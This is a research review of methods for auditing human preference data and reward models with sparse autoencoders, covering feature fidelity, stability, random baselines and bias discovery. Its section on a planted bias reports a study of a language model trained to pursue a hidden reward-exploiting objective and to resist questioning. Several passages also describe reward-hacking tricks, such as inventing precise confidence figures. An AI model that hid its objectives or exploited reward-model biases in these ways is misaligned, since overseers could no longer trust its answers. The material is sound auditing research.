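In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) worked with five open reward models and trained an encoder much like an SAE on the difference between the activations for preferred and rejected responses. They note that a sparse decomposition alone doesn't show which unit represents which trait, so they chose the traits beforehand, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and used rewritten responses to tie one unit to each. This reliably labels a unit for each chosen trait, but the labeled units can't reveal a trait that nobody listed.

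*RewardExplainer* (2026) cites only two papers on reading SAE features inside reward models. Nobody seems to have published a broad search of a current reward model like Riggs and Brinkmann's search of GPT-J, with an ablation test for each listed feature.

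## How far the features and their labels can be trusted

A list of named preferences is useful only if the features capture what raters responded to and the descriptions of those features are accurate. Movva and colleagues tested WIMHF on both points, and 2026 research on sparse autoencoders in general gives further reasons for caution.

### Predicting the choices

Movva and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the preferred response from all 32 feature activations. They compared it with a regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference and with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model from Meta. The reward model's accuracy is an estimate of how predictable the choices are, since raters are inconsistent and no model could predict their choices perfectly. A larger version with 8 billion parameters had about the same accuracy on Community Alignment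 (68.7% against 68.6%).

They report the results as AUC, which is the chance that the predictor scores response A as more likely to win in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in a randomly chosen pair that response B won.

| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain over chance that the features keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
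| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

The 93% for Chatbot Arena means that the 32 features already capture most of what a reward model learns about those votes. The features could still miss a serious bias, because a rare trait hardly affects the AUC. Suppose a trait separates the responses in 1% of pairs and determines the choice in all of them, while every other choice is a coin flip. A predictor that uses the trait gets an AUC of only 0.51.

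On HH-RLHF, the reward model's AUC is 0.289 above chance. The full embeddings keep 0.147 of that, and the SAE features keep 0.087. About half of the signal is lost when the responses become embeddings, and another fifth when the SAE compresses those embeddings. Retraining the SAE could recover only the second loss. Adding prompt interaction terms to the embeddings recovered only about 9% of the signal.

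Movva and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may be harder to explain with simple rules, but an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues points to a different explanation. Their regression on 23 named traits predicted HH-RLHF choices almost as well as a large reward model did, though GPT-4 judged each trait after reading both the prompt and the responses. The two studies used different samples, and some of the traits, such as truthfulness, are very broad. Still, much of what the SAE missed on this dataset can apparently be described in words, so the weak point is probably the embeddings.

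With 70% of the signal missing, an auditor can learn little from a trait's absence from the HH-RLHF list. The list has no feature for agreeing with the user, although Sharma and colleagues found this to be among the best predictors of these choices. It also has none for web addresses, which usually appeared in the losing response. Web addresses separated the responses in fewer than 1% of pairs, so a list of 32 features has little room for them. The features that do appear can still be real preferences.

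The predictive scores may also be a little too high for the features that an auditor can interpret, because the regression uses every feature, including those whose descriptions failed the fidelity test.

### Whether the descriptions fit

To test whether the SAE was needed, Movva and colleagues replaced it with two simpler ways of getting 32 numbers from each embedding difference. One takes the 32 positions in the embedding that vary most. The other, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. The same language models then named and tested the results. These are the averages over the seven datasets.

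| Source of the 32 numbers | Mean fidelity | Descriptions that pass the filter | Passing descriptions that don't duplicate another |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Raw embedding positions | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

A fidelity of 0.33 means that a description accounts for about 11% of the variation in its feature. However, the averages must include descriptions that failed the filter, because the 0.13 for principal components is below the 0.18 or so needed to pass. If the failing SAE descriptions scored between 0 and 0.18, the passing ones averaged between about 0.43 and 0.54, and accounted for 18% to 29% of the variation. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because the judge can only answer +1, 0 or −1 while activations vary in strength. For activations that follow a bell curve, the highest possible score is about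 0.9.

These figures support using the descriptions to find groups of pairs worth reading, but not treating "emphasizes sustainability" as a complete definition of what the feature measures.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports an average of 19.6 passing descriptions across seven datasets, or about 137 in total, but the published lists contain 160. It reports 18.0 of 32, or 56%, but its comparison of SAE sizes gives 39.3% for the same measure at the same size. The discrepancies may come from different training runs or slightly different criteria, but Movva and colleagues don't explain them. The lead over PCA is much larger than either discrepancy.

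Part of that lead could come from how the fidelity test chooses its pairs. It uses only pairs in which a feature is active, meaning nonzero. A principal component is almost never exactly zero, so PCA's test pairs include many in which the trait barely differs, which probably lowers its scores. Wedgwood and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of model judges by testing every method on 100 pairs with large values. The SAE still had 18 features with reliable descriptions, compared with 4 for PCA.

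### Annotators' reasons and researchers' ratings

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response. WIMHF never uses these explanations, so they can serve as a check on its features. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether any of the pair's active features, about four on average, matched the annotator's explanation. At least one matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Every feature matched at least 32 explanations.

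For example, one annotator said an answer about learning to sketch was helpful to a beginner because it began with basic shapes and then gave the next steps. This matched a feature for gradual preparation before taking action. Another annotator praised a plot outline for a 20-minute film for being the most structured. The most active feature there was about time management, and GPT-5 correctly rejected it.

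GPT-5 was told to ignore direction when judging matches, so an annotator who praised a response's sustainability advice would match the sustainability feature, even though such advice usually loses. Active features can also beat inactive ones fairly easily, because they describe differences between the responses and annotators are likely to mention such a difference. And annotators can be wrong about their own reasons. The result is therefore good evidence that the features capture differences people notice, but weaker evidence that those differences decided the choice.

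Movva and colleagues also asked three machine learning researchers from outside the project to rate 47 features. The team had taken the ten features with the largest coefficients in each of five datasets and kept those that still predicted choices when all ten were in the same regression. By majority vote, the researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful for understanding what people prefer.

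The researchers said whether each description was clear and whether they would explore it further. They weren't asked to check it against the preference pairs, so a clear and interesting description could still be wrong. The test also had no comparison group, such as plausible descriptions that a language model had made up. The paper reasonably calls it a basic "sniff test".

### Repeating the audit

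The random numbers an SAE starts training from can affect which features it learns. To test this, Movva and colleagues trained two SAEs on HH-RLHF with different random seeds and matched each feature in one with the feature in the other whose description was most similar. They did the same after replacing OpenAI's embedding model with ModernBERT, an open model. They report that the features were generally very similar, and print five matched pairs for each comparison.

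Most of the printed pairs look alike. In the two seed runs, "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" matched "refuses to provide harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content". Other matches are looser. With the different embedding model, a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action was paired with one for responding briefly without specific information. The second label leaves out harm, which is the reason an auditor would care about the feature.

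The paper doesn't report what share of features reappear. Every feature has a nearest match, even if the two aren't similar, so a handful of examples can't show how often the method fails. Features with similar descriptions can also be active on different pairs. A more direct check would be to run both SAEs on the same pairs, correlate the activations of matched features, and count the high correlations. All of these repeats used HH-RLHF, so the stability of the other six lists is unknown.

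An earlier study cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that only about 30% of features are shared between SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds. Those SAEs were trained on a language model's activations and had far more than 32 features. A small SAE may be more stable across seeds because it has fewer ways to divide up the data, but nobody has shown that it is.

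### Better prediction or readable features

Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of extracting 32 features from the same 27,734 pairs. Three use only the difference between the response embeddings. The other two train a small neural network to predict a model judge's choices, then look for features in its next-to-last layer, which has 32 numbers. The ranges in the table cover the three judges.

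| Method | Features with reliable descriptions, out of 32 | AUC for predicting the judge |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on the difference | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| SAE on the difference | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger SAE, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| PCA on the trained network | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| SAE on the trained network | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

For GPT-5.1, the trained network scored 0.31 above chance, while the best of the other methods scored 0.13. But almost none of the network's features could be described. The network is trained only to predict choices, so nothing makes any one of the 32 numbers in the layer correspond to a trait that people can name.

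Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the network's better predictions to nonlinearity, meaning that a trait's effect on the judge isn't constant. But the network, unlike the other methods, also received the prompt, so the comparison can't separate the effect of nonlinearity from the effect of having the prompt. The comparison does show that the embeddings contain much more information about a model judge's choices than a readable list of 32 features captures. An auditor could run both methods and treat a large gap between their scores as a warning that the readable list is incomplete.

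### Random baselines

Researchers usually test an SAE by measuring how well it reconstructs its input and whether its features have good descriptions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined whether such tests can distinguish a properly trained SAE from one with parts left random. They built three restricted versions. The first had random feature directions that never changed. The second had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In the third, the feature directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

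The researchers ran these SAEs, each with at least 73,728 features, on the activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. To test interpretability, they had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the handicapped SAEs and 90% for the trained ones. At predicting a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72. At changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

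These numbers make the match look closer than it is, because they take the best handicapped version separately for each test. The version that scored 0.73 on editing facts scored 0.66 on predicting concepts. In repeated runs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts.

The third version also leaves the SAE plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some useful direction at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would rarely have a cosine above 0.06. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, the score for editing facts only fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for concepts from 0.66 to 0.64. The tests are therefore a weak filter even if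 the baselines are imperfect.

This criticism applies to SAEs trained on a reward model's activations, such as the 32,000-feature ones that Riggs and Brinkmann trained. With so many features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Riggs's ablations show that the reward depends on the features he removed. But to show that a named feature matters more than an arbitrary one, an auditor should also remove random directions of the same size and compare the changes in score.

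A 32-feature SAE has far fewer chances than a large one to match a concept by luck. But WIMHF names and tests its features in much the same way, and the paper reports no SAE with random parts. Its closest comparison uses raw embedding positions, which were not trained to be readable. On average, 12.7 of the 32 raw positions passed the fidelity filter, so passing is weak evidence that an SAE has found a natural unit in the data. The trained SAE's higher fidelity and larger number of distinct descriptions are better evidence that training helped.

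Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs, including the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs that WIMHF combines, reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones. For an audit of preference data, this bias towards frequent features matters more than the low percentage, because an auditor doesn't need to recover every true feature but may be looking for a rare one. The bias applies to any SAE trained to minimise reconstruction error. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs.

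### Benchmarks and rewording

Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs on language model activations. Two of them, which score how cleanly removing features removes a concept, failed badly. One gave several trained SAEs higher scores than an artificial SAE built to be correct, and scores on both tended to fall as SAEs trained for longer. WIMHF uses neither measure, so these failures matter mainly to auditors choosing among ready-made SAEs for a reward model.

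The measure most like WIMHF's fidelity score, in which a language model predicts activations from a description, was quite repeatable. Two scores had to differ by about 0.016 to exceed the noise from rerunning the test. By that standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in the random-baseline experiment is small but probably not just measurement noise. However, nobody has established that the measure is accurate. Chanin couldn't check it against known features because his artificial data contained no text to describe.

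A feature should also stay active when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features that were active on a text stayed active on its paraphrases. In SAEs on GPT-2's activations, rare features stayed active 64.5% of the time when 32 features could be active at once, but only 49.7% when 128 could. Common features were much more stable. Rare features often only just make it into the active set, so after a small change in wording, another feature can displace them.

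WIMHF allows about four active features per pair and applies a fixed threshold instead of a ranking, so these percentages don't apply to it. It still sets weak activations to zero, so features near the threshold could switch on or off in the same way. Paraphrasing both responses in a few hundred pairs and checking which features change would measure how often this happens.

### Reasoning or a finished answer

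In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) selected mathematical solutions that a model had written during reinforcement learning, 1,000 with a high reward and 1,000 with a low one. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts. Some features separated the two groups very cleanly and could easily have been labelled features of good reasoning.

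The groups differed in simpler ways. In the high-reward group, 99% of the solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% in the other group. All of the high-reward solutions closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 83% of the others. A classifier that only counted words and phrases separated the groups with an AUC of about 0.84. Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer alone gave an AUC of 0.70, although that figure varied a lot between test splits. The features seem to have mostly reflected whether the model finished its solution.

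The clean separation was also partly circular, because Nagilla and colleagues picked features that distinguished the groups and then measured the separation on the same data. An SAE trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all. The study is small, with single training runs, but anyone could repeat its main comparison, which doesn't require an SAE.

Garbled responses in the preference data may distort the measured effects of other traits. This problem comes from the data, so it applies fully to audits of preference pairs, unlike the doubts about very large SAEs. In Tulu 3, the trait with the largest effect is coherent, fluent language (+43 points), which suggests that many of the losing responses were garbled. The gains for a structured, instructional response (+27) and for a block of JSON code (+22) could then partly reflect that the other response was broken. Holding word count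 constant wouldn't remove this problem, because a garbled response can be as long as a good one. An auditor could drop the pairs that contain a garbled or unfinished response and see which effects remain.

### Correlation and cause

WIMHF measures which traits correlate with being preferred. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any of these traits caused raters' choices.

In Chatbot Arena, a feature can predict votes without influencing them, because voters usually compare two different models. In a hypothetical example, the stronger model wins 65% of the time, and voters ignore formatting. Only the stronger model's response uses Markdown in 30% of the pairs, and only the weaker model's does in 10%. Among pairs where just one response uses Markdown, that response therefore wins $(30\times0.65+10\times0.35)/40=57.5\%$ of the time. On WIMHF's scale, this is a gain of 15 points,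 close to the 19 points measured in the real data. Comparing pairs written by the same two models, with and without the difference in formatting, would show that Markdown had no effect in this example.

Community Alignment avoids this problem because one model wrote all four responses each time. The 48-point loss for prose therefore can't come from a weaker model that happens to avoid lists, but it could still come from something else that tends to appear in the prose responses. The surest test is to change only the trait and ask raters to choose again. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did this with model judges, using pairs they built to be identical except for bold text or a list.

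Correlation is often enough to predict what a reward model could learn, as the baking example showed. The cause matters more when a developer decides what to do about a finding. If voters prefer Markdown itself, a model that uses it gives them what they want. If Markdown only tends to accompany better answers, the developer needs more pairs in which only the weaker answer uses Markdown.

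## Whether these audits find biases that targeted tests miss

Targeted tests can find only the biases that someone thought to test for, so the main argument for SAE audits is that they might find others. A convincing example would be a bias that nobody had named before the audit, that a second method confirms, and that a model trained on the data learns. The second method could be as simple as counting how often a phrase appears in the preference pairs.

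A bias can be a new finding even if the idea behind it is familiar. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) calls a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher may not know that it predicts which headlines people click. By the same standard, a dislike of sustainability advice can be a new finding about Community Alignment.

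| Finding | Known before the audit? | Confirmed by another method? | Learned by a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer Markdown and lists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena voters reject refusals | In part | Yes | Yes |
| HH-RLHF raters reject expressions of uncertainty | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Model judges favour refusals more than people do | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| HH-RLHF raters reject responses with web addresses | Apparently not | Yes | Yes, by one weak reward model |
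| Community Alignment annotators reject sustainability advice | Apparently not | Partly | Not tested |
| Model judges prefer concrete structures to flexibility | Apparently not | No | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 and Reddit readers disagree about legal advice | Apparently not | No | Not tested |

### Known biases, some of them sharpened

Movva and colleagues present the preferences for direct answers and structured formatting as a check on their method, because earlier researchers had already found both. The effect of length was also known, and their regression controls for it.

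The Chatbot Arena result looks more like a discovery, but two groups had found parts of it without an SAE. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that preference training on Arena data made models less safe. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *EvalTree*, which finds patterns in a dataset by prompting language models and clustering what they write. They applied it to Arena and found that many votes conflicted with safety.

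WIMHF adds detail by measuring the effect of refusing separately from the effects of caution and of avoiding sexual content, and by giving every pair an activation for each feature. Developers can use these activations to find the pairs in Arena that reward unsafe answers and decide what to do with them, instead of having to keep or drop the whole dataset.

Wedgwood and colleagues sort their findings about model judges into confirmed and new. They count the judges' preference for refusals and GPT-5.1's preference for responses from OpenAI's models as confirmed, since other researchers had reported both. They count GPT-5.1's preference for long, formal comments on academic questions as new, but it is better described as a known bias found in a new setting. Researchers had known since at least 2023 that model judges favour verbose answers, and Wedgwood and colleagues note that many features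 in the academic data are proxies for wordiness and formality.

### Apparently new findings

The penalty for web addresses comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Riggs and Brinkmann found it through the features, without setting out to test for it, and reproduced it with test prompts. A reader then counted addresses in the HH-RLHF pairs and found the same pattern in the labels, so the reward model had learned the bias, at least crudely. But nobody trained a language model against that reward model to see whether it would stop giving links, and Riggs described the reward model as weak.

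The evidence on sustainability is more mixed. The effect is large, and sustainability is one of five features that Movva and colleagues single out when they compare the SAE's features with annotators' written reasons. Those reasons are a useful second source, but the comparison did not distinguish between annotators who praised the advice and those who criticised it.

Movva and colleagues didn't test whether a reward model also applies the penalty to requests where sustainability matters. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could learn the narrower and more sensible rule of penalizing only irrelevant advice. WIMHF can't distinguish the two rules because it leaves out the prompt. A test would need only a few hundred requests on topics such as low-carbon travel, each with one answer that addresses sustainability and one that doesn't.

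The legal-advice finding is less certain, because one set of choices in that comparison may be recorded backwards, which leaves the direction of the readers' preferences in doubt. Nobody has rewritten comments and asked GPT-5.1 again to confirm that it itself dislikes bot comments that point to outside resources. The judges' preference for concrete structures over flexibility appeared in three models, but all three results come from the same SAE, so an error in the feature or its description would affect all three.

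Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that discovery methods can also find biases in specialised fields, where nobody may have listed the biases to test for. This is plausible, because a general list of traits such as truthfulness and assertiveness is unlikely to include advice to buy surveillance equipment.

### Asking a language model for principles

Researchers can also search preference data for biases that nobody named in advance without using SAEs. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show a language model individual preference pairs and ask it to propose principles that might explain the choices. They cluster the proposals, then rank them by having a language model judge which response in each pair fits each principle better.

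Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with ICAI on five datasets, running ICAI with its developers' code and settings. For each dataset, they took ICAI's top ten principles and the ten WIMHF features with the largest coefficients. They fitted a separate regression for each method's ten features, controlling for length, and counted how many were statistically significant. They then put all twenty in one regression to test what each method adds to the other, since a feature that repeats what another captures is less likely to be significant.

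| Dataset | WIMHF alone | ICAI alone | WIMHF in joint fit | ICAI in joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total, out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF did better than ICAI overall. Its lead in the joint fit was widest on Community Alignment and Reddit, at six features each, and on Community Alignment only one of ICAI's principles added anything to the SAE features. ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where all eight of its significant principles remained significant in the joint fit, compared with four of WIMHF's eight. One likely reason is that choices in this dataset depend heavily on whether a response is harmful, which a broad principle captures well. WIMHF divided harmfulness among several overlapping features, including one for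 fulfilling harmful requests and another for advice on concealing wrongdoing.

ICAI missed the preference for unsafe responses on Arena and the preference for Markdown, one of the best-documented biases in the field. On Community Alignment, it tended to miss the penalties for sustainability and luxury. Its principles were more general, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. The PKU result suggests that WIMHF missed something too, but Movva and colleagues don't list the principles that ICAI found there.

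The comparison favours WIMHF in one respect. The regression uses a language model's judgments of which response better fits each ICAI principle, but for WIMHF it uses the features' SAE activations, which contain information that their descriptions leave out. An auditor reads only the descriptions, so a fairer test would have the same language model judge the response pairs against both methods' descriptions. Movva and colleagues, who ran the comparison, developed WIMHF. They acknowledge that the number of significant features is only one measure of usefulness.

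ICAI and EvalTree both rely on prompting a language model, but only EvalTree found the unsafe votes. So when one prompting method misses a bias, that doesn't show that an SAE is needed to find it.

### Reading the examples

A reader commenting on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* asked how the method compares with looking at responses that a reward model scores highly. For example, a developer might notice that these often contain "thank you", add the phrase to an ordinary answer, and change the training data if the score rises. The reader said that people at AI companies "definitely do" this and had found very strong and mostly spurious preferences this way, such as the one for longer answers.

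Riggs conceded that his current method probably wouldn't find spurious features across a large dataset without a hypothesis, partly because it hadn't found all the features that affect the reward. But he argued that SAE features suggest hypotheses and make the tests cleaner. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for a length bias may also delete the punctuation at the end, which separately affects the reward. Checking which features changed between the two versions would reveal this.

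That second use only helps test biases that someone already suspects. No one has given one group of auditors an SAE and another group only the scored examples, then compared what they find in the same amount of time, so it is still unclear whether SAE audits find biases that targeted tests miss.

Some arithmetic suggests that an SAE, or at least counting over many pairs, can find biases in preference data that reading a sample would miss. In 13% of Community Alignment's pairs, one response emphasises sustainability more than the other, and that response loses about two times in three. Someone who reads 100 random pairs would see about 13 such cases, with about nine losses. If annotators didn't care about sustainability, nine or more losses out of 13 would still happen 13% of the time. The reader would probably notice the subject but could not tell that annotators tended to reject responses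 that emphasised it.

Scored examples are easier to read than random pairs because the reader can pick out the extremes, where a reward model's biases are strongest. Reading the extremes works best for biases that are easy to see, such as length or a stock phrase.

Another reader of the post thought the features Riggs had found were very superficial, and asked whether SAEs can only express simple features. If so, these audits would tend to find the same kind of bias that people spot by reading. Riggs attributed the superficial features to the weak reward model instead, but nobody has run the same search on a strong one to check.

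### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have done poorly in several large comparisons with simpler tools, but Peng and colleagues argue that those comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong task. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each question, they trained one classifier on a language model's activations and another on SAE features of the same activations. The classifiers trained on SAE features did no better, even with scarce data, mislabelled examples or very unequal numbers of yes and no cases.

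Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including a plain regression and asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at making a model include a given concept in its answers. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give SAE research a lower priority.

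In all of these tests the researcher names the concept first. Peng and colleagues say that SAEs should be expected to do worse in such tests, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activations it came from. A classifier trained to detect a known concept does better with the full activations. But a classifier for basketball players can't show the researcher that a different concept matters more. An SAE produces a list of concepts without the researcher naming any, and the researcher can then search the list for those that predict an outcome.

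This explains why an auditor can accept the negative results and still use an SAE. It also suggests using the SAE to list candidate traits, then measuring each one with a better tool, such as a language model that judges every pair for that trait. Movva and colleagues did this when they compared traits across datasets.

The argument doesn't show that SAEs are the best way to get the list. Peng and colleagues contrast SAEs with classifiers, steering and other tools for concepts that someone has already named. Those tools are poor at discovery almost by definition. The more relevant comparison is with methods like ICAI and EvalTree, which also produce concepts nobody specified. The position paper also isn't independent support for WIMHF, because one of the two successes it describes in detail is Peng and colleagues' own work on generating hypotheses, and Movva co-wrote both that work and the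 WIMHF paper. Peng and colleagues also say that SAEs have begun to do better on known concepts, particularly when cost matters.

### A bias planted on purpose

Auditors rarely know what a dataset or model really contains, so they can't tell how much they missed. One solution is to plant a bias and see whether auditors find it. Samuel Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. (This is a different Marks from the one who studied learned feedback patterns.)

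The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that this training had not rewarded, so it seems to have learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included SAEs, searching the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

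The exercise shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful blind audit, but not how much they contributed. The winning teams could also search the training data, which included invented documents that explicitly described the supposed errors. Real preference datasets don't contain documents describing their raters' biases, such as a dislike of web addresses. The teams also audited a language model, and an audit of preference pairs or a reward model might go differently.

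Researchers have since released an open version of the experiment built on Llama 3.3 70B. It includes copies of the model saved after training on the invented documents, after training to exploit the errors, and after further training to resist questioning. Other auditors can use these copies to compare the same tools at each stage.

A similar test of WIMHF would be easy to run, because Zhang, Xiong and colleagues have already planted a bias in preference data. They added pairs in which the response with a list always won, and these made up 0.7% of the data. A planted bias of that size would strongly affect the reward model, but it would be rarer than any feature in WIMHF's seven published feature lists, where the rarest separates 1% of pairs. Running the audit on the altered data with 32, 128 and more features would show whether a larger SAE detects the bias.

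### Discovery without an SAE

Two papers from 2026 look for biases that nobody has named in advance by having a language model propose them and then testing each proposal. *RewardExplainer* starts with two responses that a reward model has scored and looks for a behaviour that explains the difference in scores. A language model then adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples for training a better explainer with DPO.

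After this training, between 41% and 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model. For GPT-4o, without special training, the figure was 35% to 38%. More than half of the trained explainer's proposals still failed, even though all were reasonable readings of the two responses. A plausible feature description in an SAE audit can be just as wrong about what moves the score.

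Using only 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers found six mechanisms that a language model could exploit. Padding and assertive wording were familiar from targeted tests. Less familiar mechanisms included mentioning related topics that the user didn't ask about and repeating the user's own details back to them.

The most interesting of the six is a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence". Zhou and colleagues had found that raters and a reward model marked down hedging. If both findings hold, a language model could learn to replace an honest "I'm not sure" with an invented number.

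The researchers describe this discovery as free of predefined bias categories, but they trained the explainer partly on two datasets chosen to cover more patterns of reward hacking, so its training data already included examples of known biases.

They also checked whether the mechanisms matter in training. They rewrote rejected responses to include each mechanism and retrained three reward models to prefer the better response anyway. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, the models' accuracy rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced 60% to 71% of those gains, so targeting the mechanisms added only a modest improvement. On a second test, JudgeBiasBench, ordinary data produced only 19% to 32% of the gain for the two reward models that improved most.

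In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) require each proposed pattern to be a short piece of code that returns true or false for a text, for example by checking whether a response has more than a certain number of list items. A language model writes the code after seeing examples without their labels. The researchers run the code on all the data and keep a pattern only if it predicts the label in one part and again in a held-out part. To check whether a trained model relies on a pattern, they edit it out of the text and see whether the model's prediction changes.

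Their main experiments show why the last step matters. In a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, they found ten patterns that predicted the label. They then tested two language models trained on that data. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. One of the strongest patterns in the data, an "always" in the first sentence and a "never" in the second, affected neither model. WIMHF's regressions stop at the equivalent of the first step, so a model trained on the data may not learn some of the preferences on its lists.

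Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery stage on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, but did not test whether any model relies on the patterns they found. They found several known biases, including length and Markdown headings. In the mathematics questions, an instructional opening predicted the preferred answer. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly. The refusal pattern may not be a bias, because refusing is often the correct answer to a dangerous request. In the set that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived.

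Ravuru and Srivastava say that UNMASK, which relies on code, can't detect biases of topic or style that no simple rule expresses. A list of words such as "eco-friendly" might catch part of the sustainability effect, but UNMASK would miss a preference for flexible over concrete thinking. WIMHF can find such preferences because embeddings represent meaning as well as surface wording. But a rule in code is an exact definition, so UNMASK avoids the problem of a description that only partly fits its feature.

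Neither paper compares its method with an SAE audit. *RewardExplainer* uses GPT-4o and an older method with a fixed list of traits as baselines, while Ravuru and Srivastava use single-word statistics and unfiltered proposals from a language model. Movva and colleagues' comparison with ICAI is therefore the most direct evidence on whether an SAE finds more than asking a language model directly.

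## Experiments that change the training data

A developer who learns that raters rejected refusals or marked down sustainability advice can change what a model learns from the preference data. Three research groups have tested this by using SAE features to decide what to change, training a model on the result and measuring the effect. Two of the groups trained only reward models, and one trained language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

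### Reversing votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena's voters usually rejected refusals, often in favour of an unsafe response. Movva and colleagues tested whether relabelling some of those pairs would make a reward model safer. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature had its largest values, then trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the modified data.

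They scored the model on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark on which guessing gives 25%. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions, which is well below chance, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. Training with 1,000 pairs relabelled raised the score to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, which include mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

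The "+37%" gain in the paper's abstract is in percentage points (46.2 − 8.9 = 37.3). Accuracy rose about fivefold, but the reward model trained on the relabelled data still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

The result also covers only the reward model, because Movva and colleagues did not use it to train a chat model. A language model trained against the new scores would probably refuse more dangerous requests, but how many more would depend on the training method and on how the language model behaved beforehand. Stable scores on mathematics and instruction following also can't show whether the reward model now favours needless refusals.

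Swapping the labels works here because the votes at the top of the ranking went so heavily against refusing. Across all the pairs where the feature is active, the refusing response still wins about a third of the time, and swapping the labels on those wins would turn votes for refusing into votes for complying. Anyone relabelling pairs further down the list should first check which response won, and whether the losing response was a warranted refusal or just an evasive answer.

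### The effect on Arena's rankings

Arena's votes also produce a public ranking of chat models. Each model gets an Elo rating, as chess players do, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time.

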